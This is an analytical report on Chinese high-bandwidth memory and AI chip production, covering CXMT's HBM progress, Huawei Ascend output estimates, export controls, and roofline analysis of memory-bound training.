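Huawei sells the memory in both versions of the Ascend 950 under its own brand. Downing notes that Huawei ships its HBM "without a named source", so outsiders have to infer from the specifications what the memory is and who might have made it.

Epoch AI argues that the 950PR doesn't use HBM, partly because a purported photograph of the chip shows the memory modules too far from the logic dies for HBM. The layout looks more like LPDDR, the cheap, low-power memory in phones and laptops, which CXMT already makes in quantity. Alternatively, CXMT might have designed something non-standard for Huawei. In either case, the amount of own-brand memory Huawei ships doesn't reliably indicate how much HBM China can produce.

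For the 950DT, Epoch AI thinks the memory could come from CXMT, from the smaller Chinese manufacturer XMC or from smugglers. Huawei lists versions with 96 GB and 144 GB, both at 4 TB/s. Those numbers would fit either four stacks of HBM3E, at 24 or 36 GB and 1 TB/s each, or six slower stacks of HBM3. The difference matters if CXMT is the supplier, because four of its stacks running at HBM3 speed would provide only about 3.3 TB/s, less than Huawei specifies.

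### What limits further progress

An HBM stack consists of DRAM dies, a base die underneath them and the bonds that join them. Zakaria (2025) examines each part in *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* and finds that each becomes difficult for CXMT at a different generation.

A DRAM cell stores one bit as a charge in a tiny capacitor, which a transistor connects to a wire to read it. Smaller cells let a manufacturer fit more data on a die, and usually make the memory faster while using less power. The industry names its successive manufacturing processes 1x, 1y, 1z, 1α, 1β and 1γ (Samsung calls the last three 1a, 1b and 1c). Micron's 1γ memory is 15 per cent faster than its 1β memory and uses 20 per cent less power. In 2025 CXMT was at 1z, three steps behind the leaders. That is good enough for HBM3, but Wang considers 1α or 1β essential for HBM3E. An older process could be one reason CXMT's HBM3E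 performs like the previous generation.

The hardest features to print are the contacts that join each transistor to its wire and its capacitor. They have to pass between other structures without touching them, and there is less room with each generation. Leading manufacturers now print some of these layers with EUV light. CXMT, like SMIC, has only the older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines. It can use them to print a coarse pattern, then coat the edges of the lines with another material and use the coatings as a finer pattern. Doing this twice makes the lines four times as dense. Micron used this method instead of EUV up to and including 1β, and Zakaria thinks CXMT can do the same but will probably stall at 1γ.

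Other parts of DRAM manufacturing look less difficult. The capacitors sit in holes 40 to 60 times as deep as they are wide, and the vertical connections between dies also need holes. According to their brochures, the Chinese toolmakers AMEC and Naura sell machines that can etch both. Zakaria also reported that CXMT was struggling with high-κ metal gates, which reduce leakage in the transistors around the edge of the memory array and helped SK Hynix raise speed by a third. CXMT seems to have made progress since then, as *China memory catch-up broadens* (Li, 2026) describes it as using high-κ materials in mass production.

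Wang worries more about equipment. The 2024 controls cover tools for etching and for making the vertical connections, and American toolmakers had to withdraw the maintenance engineers stationed at CXMT. He thought CXMT's stockpiled machines would probably last through 2026 or 2027. If he is right, the company could keep improving its process but struggle to build more production lines.

The base die becomes an obstacle at HBM4. It handles all the signals that enter and leave the stack, so it limits bandwidth however good the DRAM above it is. Up to HBM3E, manufacturers could make it on the same kind of production line as the DRAM. HBM4 has twice as many pins and they run faster, so SK Hynix and Samsung have moved to logic-chip processes, and Samsung's HBM4 has a 4 nm base die. China can't make 4 nm dies in quantity. CXMT could still use a DRAM process, which Zakaria estimates would reduce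 bandwidth by about 10 per cent, or a 12 nm-class logic die, which SMIC should be able to make, since it already mass-produces chips at 7 nm. Export rules probably wouldn't stop TSMC from making a better base die for CXMT, but TSMC might well refuse for political reasons.

CXMT is already having trouble with bonding. Samsung and Micron press and heat the dies one at a time, with a film between them. SK Hynix places the whole stack, heats it once and fills the gaps with a liquid resin, which is faster and carries heat away better. CXMT has reportedly chosen SK Hynix's method, but thin dies tend to warp under it, and the resin has to suit each company's process. SK Hynix spent years developing its own resin with the Japanese firm Namics, which supplies it exclusively. CXMT mostly needs practice, since export controls still allowed it to buy bonding equipment in late 2025.

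Practice matters so much because failures compound as layers are added. Suppose a stack works only if all eight of its layers go on correctly, and nothing else can go wrong. If each layer succeeds 96 per cent of the time, about 72 per cent of stacks will work. At 85 per cent per layer, only 27 per cent will. A modest difference in the success rate per layer could therefore produce a gap as large as the one between SK Hynix and CXMT, although in reality bad dies and other faults contribute too. With twelve layers, the shares of working stacks would fall to 61 and 14 per cent.

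Taller stacks run hotter because the dies in the middle have no direct way to shed heat. Zakaria says HBM failures are the leading cause of breakdowns in AI chips. Doubling the pins in HBM4 also increased the power they draw. Samsung had to redesign the circuits that supply power and carry signals through the stack. It says its HBM4 is 40 per cent more energy-efficient than its HBM3E and dissipates heat 30 per cent better. CXMT will have to solve the same problem with less experience.

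### Whether the most advanced HBM needs EUV

In his conversation with Patel, Huang also denied that making the most advanced HBM requires EUV machines. He was right about HBM3E. Micron's HBM3E is as fast as any competitor's, and its DRAM dies are made with Micron's 1β process, which doesn't use EUV.

Micron's HBM4 is harder to judge because its speed is disputed. It used a 1β die for the base as well, and late in 2025 Zakaria put its speed at 8 to 9 Gb/s per pin, while SK Hynix and Samsung were reaching 10 or more. Micron said it was already sampling HBM4 at 11 Gb/s, a figure Zakaria considered misleading. Either speed would mean that a manufacturer can meet the HBM4 standard without EUV, but only Micron's figure would show that it can get close to the top speed. Samsung's 11.7 Gb/s part combines its newest DRAM with a 4 nm logic die, which manufacturers make using EUV. For the next generation,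 HBM4E, Micron has turned to TSMC for an advanced base die.

The word "needs" is also too strong for some of the evidence on the other side. Zakaria warns that DRAM beyond 1β will either be impossible without EUV or have terrible yields, but he cites milder estimates, in which EUV improves yield by 3 to 5 per cent and removes 20 to 30 per cent of the process steps. These estimates suggest a serious extra cost more than an absolute barrier, though they come from companies that were free to use EUV wherever it helped most.

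Huang's denial is thus right for HBM3E and a basic HBM4, but probably wrong for the fastest memory on sale today. It also supports his case less than it appears to, because CXMT's present difficulties lie in other parts of the process. HBM3E doesn't require EUV, yet CXMT still has to discard or rework 70 to 80 per cent of what it makes.

### Generations, years and bandwidth

CXMT is now one generation behind, with HBM3E in limited production while its rivals ship HBM4. Epoch AI puts the gap at two generations, and a year ago Zakaria put it at more than two. These counts depend on whether a generation begins with samples or with volume production. They also hide how much the generations differ. HBM3E had between a quarter and a half more bandwidth than HBM3, whereas a stack of Samsung's HBM4 has about two and a half times the bandwidth of its fastest HBM3E, so a one-generation gap that was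 a small handicap in 2024 is a large one now. Counting generations also misses differences between products of the same generation, and CXMT's HBM3E apparently falls short of the performance its name implies.

Measuring the gap in years gives a sense of the pace, but the result is just as sensitive to the starting point. SK Hynix began mass production of HBM3E in March 2024, so if CXMT starts limited production by the end of 2026, it will be a little under three years behind. But CXMT's test performance puts its memory with the HBM3 that SK Hynix was mass-producing in June 2022, which would make the lag four and a half years. Wang estimated the gap at six to eight years in December 2024 and at three to four the following April. CXMT had shipped nothing new in between, but Wang had learned about its plans, at least one of which later ran late.

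The performance gap can also widen while the lag in years stays the same. Nvidia's memory bandwidth rose from 8 TB/s to 22 TB/s in one generation. Huawei's roadmap has the Ascend 970 reaching 14.4 TB/s at the end of 2028. That would be a large increase from 4 TB/s, but still well below the 22 TB/s that Nvidia's Rubin offers in 2026.

Bandwidth is the measure closest to what a lab cares about, but it is also the easiest to choose selectively. Huawei chips on sale this year include the 910C, which matches the H100's bandwidth, and the 950PR, which has a fourteenth of Rubin's. These figures are also peak ratings, which real programs rarely reach. The 910C gets its 3.2 TB/s from memory made in South Korea, and Huawei can't keep making the chip once its stockpile of foreign stacks runs out, which Epoch AI expects to happen by the end of this year.

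## Counting how many AI chips China can build

The scarcer part, logic dies or HBM, sets the number of chips China can finish, and some packages also fail in assembly. The calculation is:

finished chips = packaging yield × the smaller of (logic dies ÷ dies per chip) and (HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two logic dies and eight stacks of HBM. If Huawei had 2 million good dies and 4 million stacks, it would have enough dies for 1 million chips but enough stacks for only 500,000. If a fifth of the packages then failed, it would finish 400,000 chips. Another million logic dies would not raise that number, so Huang's argument holds only if both parts are plentiful.

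### Logic dies from TSMC and SMIC

Huawei got its first large supply of AI logic dies from TSMC, in violation of American export controls. According to Epoch AI, it bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers in 2024 through the Chinese company Sophgo. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report by Dylan Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), estimates that Huawei got more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC, enough for 1.45 million 910Cs. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis expected these dies to run out within nine months.

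SMIC has to supply the rest. Patel and colleagues conservatively estimate that it could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm or better at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. The number of chips these wafers produce depends on yield. If defects land at random, the share of dies without one is roughly:

yield = e^(−die area × defects per unit of area)

Epoch AI gives an example in which 70 per cent of Huawei's phone processors work, at 137 square millimetres each. At the same density of defects, only 12 per cent of 800 mm² dies would work. The figure would be 18 per cent for the 910C's dies, which are about 665 mm², and 35 per cent for the Ascend 950's, which are about 400 mm². A standard wafer has room for about 80 of the 910C's dies, of which 14 would work, or 143 of the 950's, of which 50 would work. Each chip needs two dies, so a wafer would yield seven 910C chips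 or 25 of the 950. This difference is probably why Huawei made the 950's dies smaller.

The 70 per cent is only an illustration, and SMIC doesn't publish its yields. But even at these poor rates, the logic dies for the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 would take about 11,000 wafers a month, around a fifth of SMIC's capacity. SMIC also makes phone processors and other companies' AI chips on the same lines, but it has room to give Huawei more. With 20,000 wafers a month, it could plausibly make millions of Ascend dies a year. Patel and colleagues say it would make millions a month, but that can't be right for the 910C, because 20,000 wafers have room for only 1.6 million such dies even without defects.

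Huawei is also building its own factories, and spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024. Patel and colleagues believe Huawei still gets network switches and data-centre processors from TSMC through shell companies, which leaves more of SMIC's capacity for AI chips.

So Huang is right about logic chips in the sense that China can make more of them than it has memory for, but its supply is small by world standards. Epoch AI's estimates imply that TSMC sold about 325,000 wafers a month from its 3 nm and 5 nm processes at the end of 2025. That is seven times SMIC's capacity, and TSMC's wafers had denser transistors.

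### The stockpile of foreign memory

Estimates of the HBM that Chinese companies bought before the American controls took full effect range from 7 to 13 million stacks, mostly because they cover different periods and suppliers. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks between the announcement of the controls on 2 December 2024 and the deadline for full compliance on 31 December. Earlier sales bring Samsung's total to 11.4 million, and other suppliers and routes bring China's total to 13 million. Grunewald and Akula (2026), in *High-Bandwidth Memory*, also arrive at 13 million, but they attribute all 6 million stacks from before the announcement to Samsung.

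At eight stacks per chip, 13 million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. That is a ceiling, because other companies took some of the memory and some packages failed. Epoch AI's calculation of what Huawei had left at the start of 2026 goes as follows:

1. Huawei received 80 per cent of the stockpile, or 10.4 million stacks.
2. In late 2024 and 2025 it made 300,000 of the older 910B, with four stacks each, and 610,000 of the 910C. Those chips contain 6.1 million stacks. With a packaging yield of 80 per cent, Huawei used up 7.6 million to make them.
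3. That leaves 2.8 million stacks, enough to start 350,000 more 910Cs and finish 280,000.

The number of chips Huawei could still finish depends heavily on its assumed share of the stockpile. It could finish only 150,000 more if it received 70 per cent, but 410,000 more if it received 90 per cent.

The HBM stockpile was also roughly the right size for the TSMC dies. Both the 910B and the 910C use four stacks per logic die, so 2.9 million dies need 11.6 million stacks. Huawei could then get new dies from SMIC, but it had no comparable source of new HBM.

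### What the December 2024 control covers

The control applies to HBM stacks sold on their own. BIS requires a licence to export a stack that moves more than 2 GB/s per square millimetre. SemiAnalysis first described this limit as covering only memory more advanced than HBM2E, but later correctly included HBM2E. An HBM2E stack moving 410 GB/s would have to cover more than 200 mm², about twice its real size, to stay within the limit. Even the HBM2 that Huang named is over the limit, so China can't freely import that either.

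The rule did not restrict HBM already built into a chip, and smugglers exploited this gap. According to Grunewald and Akula, several Taiwanese companies reportedly attached Samsung stacks loosely to very simple processors so that buyers in China could remove them. Patel and colleagues thought this trade had stopped by September 2025, because the companies' revenues had returned to normal. But *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, June 2026) reported that some Chinese companies were still getting HBM3, by buying it through foreign offices and partner companies and by recovering it from shipments of partly assembled modules.

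Epoch AI estimates the amount of smuggled HBM from the monthly revenues of two Samsung distributors that allegedly took part. It counts revenue above their usual level as sales of smuggled memory and assumes a price of $15 per gigabyte. This implies enough smuggled memory in 2025 to leave about 150,000 chips' worth of the stockpile for 2026, and enough in 2026 for 80,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips. Epoch AI calls the estimate highly speculative. It would be too high if smugglers charged more than $15 per gigabyte, but it also leaves out any HBM that came through other companies.

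The December rules also cover some of the equipment for making HBM, with exemptions for companies based in Japan and the Netherlands. CXMT was left off the Entity List, which would have required American suppliers to get licences to sell to it. Grunewald and Akula attribute its omission partly to Japanese lobbying on behalf of the toolmaker Tokyo Electron.

### How much HBM CXMT can make

Wang and colleagues estimate that at the end of 2025 CXMT used only about 5,000 of the roughly 265,000 wafers it processed each month for HBM. They expect that monthly number to reach nearly 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 a year later and 100,000 at the end of 2028.

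Commercial incentives also limit CXMT's HBM production. During the current memory shortage, ordinary DRAM earns the company much higher margins than HBM, and a wafer of it holds more than three times as much usable memory. HBM doesn't appear in the prospectus for CXMT's stock market listing. Wang and colleagues assume that the government will push the company to make more HBM, so their forecast depends partly on Chinese policy. Beijing could push harder, though CXMT would still need equipment to convert its ordinary DRAM lines to HBM.

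For eight-high HBM3, Wang and colleagues assume that 35 per cent of the DRAM dies work and that 70 per cent of the stacks made from them work, for an overall yield of about 25 per cent. A wafer holds about 580 dies of 110 mm², a typical size for HBM. That is enough for 72 stacks if nothing fails, or 18 at a 25 per cent yield. The 950DT uses four stacks, so each wafer supplies enough memory for four or five chips.

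### Epoch AI's count for 2026

Epoch AI adds these sources together and includes the 950PR, a chip that doesn't use HBM. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, almost twice as many as in 2025. To compare them with Nvidia's, it converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak arithmetic speed by that of an H100. A 950 counts for about 0.5 and a 910C for about 0.8. The last column is calculated from these values.

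| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign stockpile | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

The 910C figure adds the 280,000 chips from the remaining stockpile to the 150,000 that smuggling in 2025 made possible. The total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report of Huawei's plans, which gives it some outside support.

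Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in the same year, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Measured in H100 equivalents, Huawei's output from all sources of memory would be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or 6 per cent at the most favourable end of Epoch AI's range.

Epoch AI also gives a much larger ratio, nearly 200, which compares Nvidia's output with only the 240,000 Huawei chips that use Chinese HBM. This ratio indicates how much Huawei depends on foreign memory, but it understates what China can make alone because it excludes the 950PR. If the 950PR's memory is also Chinese, as Epoch AI thinks likely, Huawei could make about 500,000 H100-equivalents without foreign memory, and Nvidia's output would be about 46 times that.

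These numbers look less hopeless for Huawei when compared with what one training run needs. A run of 10^27 FLOP, a reasonable guess for the largest models of 2026, takes about 165,000 H100s for 100 days at 35 per cent utilisation. The chips Huawei produces in the year have about five times the combined peak speed of those H100s. But more than 40 per cent of that speed comes from the 950PR, which has slow memory, and no single lab gets all the chips. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that Huawei said in September it had shipped more than 1,000 "supernodes", its name for large groups of linked chips, to more than 370 customers. Huawei didn't say how many chips they contained, but if each had 384, like its CloudMatrix system, the average customer would have about 1,000 chips. Some customers must have far more, but China's supply is clearly spread across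 many buyers.

Other forecasts for 2026 differ mostly in how much HBM they expect China to make. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expected about 2 million stacks from CXMT, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, and thought Huawei would make fewer than a million chips without more foreign HBM. They estimated that it could make over 5 million with unlimited HBM. Grunewald and Akula expected about 7 million stacks from all Chinese makers, enough for about 600,000 chips after packaging losses. (They write "dies", but their arithmetic works only for stacks.) Epoch AI's figures imply only about 1.5 million stacks. Its total is higher than SemiAnalysis's mainly because half of the chips it counts don't need HBM.

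### Whether the autumn reports undercut the estimate

Epoch AI's estimate includes 240,000 chips with Chinese memory, and the yield of 20 to 30 per cent that Reuters reported in October for CXMT's HBM3E doesn't by itself contradict it. Allowing for packaging failures, CXMT would need to make about 1.4 million good stacks to supply those chips and its other customers, which would take about 78,000 wafers at a yield of 25 per cent. Epoch AI allows five months from starting a wafer to finishing a chip, so CXMT had to start those wafers by the end of July. If its HBM capacity rose steadily towards Wang and colleagues' forecast, it would have started about 86,000 wafers between January and the end of July.

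CXMT may have started far fewer wafers than the forecast implies, and many of the 240,000 chips should probably be counted in 2027 instead. In June, Wang and colleagues thought CXMT was still struggling to supply eight-high HBM3 reliably. Even limited production of HBM3E was not due until around the end of the year, and in late November Downing found no volume production of any Chinese HBM.

Removing all of them would reduce Huawei's 2026 output to about 760,000 H100-equivalents and raise Nvidia's lead from about 25 times to 30. The total would therefore change fairly little if CXMT did worse than expected, but the ratio of 200 depends entirely on those chips and probably overstates Huawei's position in 2026.

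The behaviour of Chinese companies and officials also suggests a shortage. Popa cites Reuters' sources as saying that Chinese AI chipmakers can't get enough advanced memory to raise output. According to Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, Huawei openly admitted in September that supply cannot keep up. Patel and colleagues report that when China asked the United States to relax its chip controls during trade talks in 2025, it asked about HBM, not lithography tools or access to TSMC. Huang's claim that China has plenty of HBM does not fit this evidence, whichever generation he meant.

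### Projections to 2028 and 2030

Epoch AI expects Huawei's output in 2028 to reach about 1 million H100-equivalents, counting only chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory. It expects Nvidia's total output that year to reach nearly 100 million H100-equivalents.

| Nvidia's lead over Huawei with Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Compute per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7× | 9× |
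| Total compute | nearly 200× | about 100× |

China's memory supply grows quickly in this projection, but Nvidia's chips do so much more arithmetic per gigabyte of memory that the gap in total computing power only halves. The gap in memory bandwidth shrinks from 71 times to 32 times.

The 2028 figures depend on SemiAnalysis's wafer forecasts and on HBM remaining scarcer than logic or packaging capacity. Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75 to 65 per cent as other Chinese designers compete for it, and that the smaller manufacturer XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells it all to Huawei. Reports of the memory in Nvidia's future Rubin Ultra chip range from 192 GB to 1 TB, and Epoch AI uses 256 GB. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, Nvidia makes more than 20 times as much compute as Huawei does with Chinese HBM.

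Huawei would have to smuggle an enormous amount of HBM to bring its output much closer to Nvidia's. If it smuggled ten times as much in 2028 as it got from Chinese factories, at a cost of over $40 billion, its output would reach about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI considers that much smuggling implausible.

Epoch AI's estimate for 2030 is rougher. It assumes that Chinese companies process 2 million DRAM wafers a month, a figure Epoch AI calls optimistic, and use 30 per cent of them for HBM. That would be about 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, or 12 to 18 per cent of Nvidia's output in 2028. The estimate also relies on guessed specifications for the Ascend 980, which Huawei has not described, and Epoch AI considers those guesses highly uncertain.

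The compute a lab needs to match the largest training run is growing faster than this supply. Nesov projects runs of 2 × 10^28 FLOP in 2028. Finishing one in 100 days would take about 3.3 million H100s, more than three times that year's output of chips with Chinese HBM. Chips from earlier years and chips with other memory would help, and a lab could train for longer. By contrast, Huawei's 2026 output is enough on paper for that year's largest run several times over, partly because of a stockpile it can use only once.

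### Other chipmakers on both sides

Comparing Huawei with Nvidia leaves out the other chipmakers in both countries. Chinese companies shipped 1.65 million AI chips in 2025, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited in The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. Huawei shipped about half of them. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head shipped 265,000, and Cambricon and Baidu's Kunlunxin shipped 116,000 each.

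Most of these other chips are weaker than Huawei's. Epoch AI attributes about 80 per cent of China's domestic AI compute to Huawei, which implies that the average chip from its Chinese rivals has only a quarter of the computing power. If the same share holds in 2026, all Chinese companies together will make about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication, forecasts 2.12 million high-end Chinese chips for the year, more than half of them from Huawei. It estimates that these will make up about 13 per cent of the world market by number of chips, which is much larger than China's share of compute.

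Outside China, Google and Amazon design AI chips for their own data centres, and AMD sells chips that compete with Nvidia's. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia uses 52 per cent of the world's HBM in 2026. If the other buyers got as much compute from each gigabyte as Nvidia does, total output outside China would be about 44 million H100-equivalents. That is probably too high, since Nvidia's newest chips do more arithmetic per gigabyte than most rivals'. With every company included, output outside China is therefore between 20 and 40 times China's, close to the ratio for Nvidia and Huawei alone. This compares what companies make, not what labs in each country can use, since Chinese labs also use Nvidia chips.

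### Huang's "millions" of chips

When Dwarkesh Patel asked how many chips Huawei had shipped in its record year, Huang replied, "A ton. Millions." IDC counted about 812,000 in 2025, SemiAnalysis 805,000, and Epoch AI 800,000. Huang's number was at least double Huawei's shipments and more than those of all Chinese companies combined. A record year for Huawei as a whole is weak evidence about AI chips, because the company also sells phones and network equipment.

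A more generous count gets closer. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 chips in 2024, which brings the total for 2024 and 2025 to 1.3 million. Most of the 2025 chips contain two logic dies, and counting dies instead of chips raises that total to about 2 million. Nvidia once counted this way too, naming its Rubin rack NVL144 after the number of dies before renaming it NVL72 after the number of packages. If Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is right, Huawei will have shipped 2.8 million finished chips from 2024 through 2026.

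American officials, by contrast, underestimated production. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who headed BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Patel and colleagues rejected a reported figure of 200,000 as far too low, and IDC's count supports them. That figure makes sense only if it excludes chips made with the TSMC dies and Samsung memory that Huawei already had.

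### Whether 7 nm chips are "essentially Hopper"

Huang also said that "7nm chips are essentially Hopper", Nvidia's 2022 generation, which includes the H100 and H200. The comparison is reasonable for the 910C, which has about 80 per cent of the H100's speed with 16-bit numbers and nearly the same memory bandwidth. But the 910C needs about 1,330 mm² of logic, while the H100 uses a single 814 mm² die made on a denser, 5 nm-class process. The 910C also lacks native support for FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format that lets the H100 work twice as fast as it does with 16-bit numbers.

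The 950 supports FP8 and has about as much logic area as the H100, but is only half as fast. Huang's comparison therefore overrates the chip Huawei now makes in the largest numbers. The 950PR also has less than half the H100's memory bandwidth.

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's datacenter GPUs doubled every 1.43 years. At that pace, the B300's five- to sevenfold lead over Huawei's 950 equals three to four years of progress, which agrees with Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's lag.

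Hopper is still good enough for much frontier work, but a lab would need at least two 950s to replace each H100.

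## Working out when memory bandwidth limits training

Two Ascend 950s can replace an H100 only in work limited by arithmetic speed. In other work, chips spend most of their time waiting for data from memory, so the fair comparison is between their memory bandwidths. How much China's slower memory holds back training therefore depends on which limit applies to each kind of training.

### The roofline model

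Engineers work this out with a calculation called the roofline model, which compares one number for the job with one number for the chip. The job's arithmetic intensity is the number of operations it does for each byte it moves between memory and the logic die. The chip's balance is its peak FLOP/s divided by its memory bandwidth, or the number of operations it could do in the time it takes to move one byte. ATPESC's *Tools Roofline* (2026), a set of training slides from Argonne National Laboratory, gives the highest speed a job can reach:

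speed = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

The Ascend 910C peaks at 0.78 PFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and moves 3.2 TB/s, so its balance is about 240 operations per byte. A job with an intensity of 60 can run at no more than 60 × 3.2 TB/s, or 0.19 PFLOP/s, which is a quarter of the chip's peak. Doubling the memory bandwidth would double the job's speed. A job with an intensity of 1,000 can run at the full 0.78 PFLOP/s, so faster memory would not help it.

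The formula gives a ceiling on speed and assumes that the chip fetches the next data while it works on the last. A chip that can't overlap the two may take up to twice as long. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of *How To Scale Your Model*, an online textbook written at Google DeepMind, adds that an H100 usually reaches only 80 to 85 per cent of its advertised peak.

| Chip | Number format | Peak (PFLOP/s) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Balance (operations per byte) |
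|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 16-bit | 0.31 | 1.5 | 210 |
| Ascend 910C | 16-bit | 0.78 | 3.2 | 240 |
| Nvidia H100 | 16-bit | 0.99 | 3.35 | 295 |
| Nvidia B300 | 16-bit | 2.5 | 8 | 310 |
| Ascend 950DT | 8-bit | 1 | 4 | 250 |
| Ascend 950PR | 8-bit | 1 | 1.6 | 625 |
| Nvidia H100 | 8-bit | 2 | 3.35 | 590 |
| Nvidia B300 | 8-bit | 5 | 8 | 625 |

The 16-bit Nvidia figures come from a table in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). A chip with a lower balance needs less arithmetic per byte to stay busy. The 910C has a lower balance than the H100 or the B300, and at 8 bits the 950DT has less than half the balance of either Nvidia chip. The 950PR has slow memory, but its balance is the same as the B300's because it has a fifth of the B300's bandwidth and a fifth of its arithmetic speed.

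Huawei's chips are thus slow in both arithmetic and memory bandwidth, and their bandwidth is not unusually low relative to their arithmetic speed. This is partly because Nvidia's logic has improved faster than its memory. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's datacenter chips doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years, less than half the pace of their 16-bit arithmetic. If Huawei gave its chips faster logic but kept the same memory, they would have less bandwidth relative to their arithmetic speed.

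### Why pretraining rarely waits for memory

A language model does most of its arithmetic by multiplying tokens by matrices of weights. Suppose a chip processes a batch of B tokens, each represented by D numbers, and multiplies them by a weight matrix with D rows and F columns. The result has B × F numbers, and each one takes about D multiplications and D additions, so the chip does 2BDF operations. A 16-bit number takes two bytes. The chip therefore reads 2BD bytes of token data and 2DF bytes of weights, then writes 2BF bytes of results:

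intensity = 2BDF ÷ (2BD + 2DF + 2BF) = BDF ÷ (BD + DF + BF)

In large models D and F are in the thousands. If B is much smaller than both, DF is by far the largest term in the denominator, so the intensity is roughly B. The chip fetches two bytes for each weight and then does two operations with it for every token in the batch.

A 910C therefore needs a batch of about 240 tokens to keep its logic busy, an H100 about 295 and a B300 about 310. With 8-bit numbers, each weight takes one byte, so the intensity is 2B and the required batch is half the chip's balance. That is 125 tokens for the 950DT and about 310 for the 950PR.

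Pretraining uses far larger batches. How To Scale Your Model gives the example of 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens split across 128 chips, or about 16,000 tokens per chip. B is no longer small, so the full formula is needed. With D and F both at 8,192, the intensity is about 3,300, nearly 14 times the 910C's balance. On paper, the chip could lose more than 90 per cent of its memory bandwidth before this multiplication slowed down.

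Real programs have a smaller margin than that. A logic die can't hold whole matrices, so it works on tiles that fit in its small on-chip memory and reads some data several times. With square tiles of 16-bit numbers, the intensity is half the tile's width, however large the batch, so a program for the 910C needs tiles about 480 numbers wide to reach a balance of 240. Poor software can therefore leave a job limited by memory bandwidth when arithmetic should be the limit, and Blablová and Rahman report that developers often find Huawei's software unstable and badly documented.

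### The parts of pretraining that can wait for memory

Attention is the step in which a model compares each token with the others in its context. Blablová and Rahman list it among the operations that memory limits, whereas How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* finds that arithmetic limits it whenever the model processes a long text all at once. Comparing T tokens with one another produces a T × T table of scores, and the limit depends on whether the program writes that table to memory and reads it back. If it does, the intensity can't exceed the length of the lists of numbers being compared, commonly 128, which is well below the balance of any of these chips. FlashAttention works through the table in pieces and never writes it to memory. The intensity is then about T/2, or roughly 2,000 for a 4,096-token text, so longer contexts make pretraining less dependent on memory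 bandwidth.

Mixture-of-experts models need more memory bandwidth relative to computation because they split each batch among groups of weights called experts. Each token uses only a few experts, but the chip still has to fetch nearly all of them for the whole batch. According to *Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026), a technical blog post, DeepSeek V3 uses about 37 billion of its roughly 700 billion weights for each token. The average expert therefore processes about a nineteenth of the batch, and a 910C needs about 4,500 tokens instead of 240 to avoid being limited by memory bandwidth. The 16,000 tokens in the pretraining example are still enough, but they are less than four times the minimum. Labs can widen this margin by placing a few experts on each chip and sending it tokens from many other chips, which shifts part of the load from memory to the links between chips.

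After each batch, a program called the optimiser adjusts every weight, using running averages it keeps for each one. Memory bandwidth always limits this step because it involves only a few operations per byte, but it runs only once per batch. *All About Transformer Inference* puts the weights of a 13-billion-weight model at about 40 GB during training and the optimiser's records at 100 GB. Together, 128 910Cs sharing this data can read and rewrite it all in 0.7 milliseconds. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so at 35 per cent utilisation the same chips need 4.7 seconds to do the arithmetic for a batch of 2.1 million tokens.

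Memory capacity can matter more than the optimiser, because it limits how large the batch can be. Training the same model produces about 2.5 TB of intermediate results, which the chips must keep until they have calculated the corrections to the weights. Together with the weights and the optimiser's records, this would fill 21 Huawei 910Cs or 950PRs, which have 128 GB each, compared with 33 H100s or 10 B300s. Huawei's chips therefore have more room than the H100 but less than the B300. A lab that runs out of memory can shrink the batch, which lowers the intensity, or discard some intermediate results and recalculate them later, which takes extra arithmetic.

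Comparing Huawei's Ascend 950DT and 950PR can isolate the effect of memory bandwidth, because the two chips share a logic die but the 950DT's memory is 2.5 times as fast. If a 950DT spent a tenth of its pretraining time waiting for memory, a 950PR would take 15 per cent longer to do the same work. If it spent a fifth, the 950PR would take 30 per cent longer. These fractions are illustrative, since Huawei hasn't published the real ones, but in both cases the slowdown is far smaller than the difference in bandwidth.

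### GPT-4 and the A100

The best precedent for Huang's view is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI has never said what hardware it used, but leaked accounts describe about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100s running for around three months, or roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP in total. The A100 came out in 2020 with HBM2, and a later version used HBM2E. The first version had about 1.5 TB/s of bandwidth, slightly less than the 950PR and under half as much as the 910C. If the accounts are right, memory of the generation Huang named was good enough to pretrain the best model of its time.

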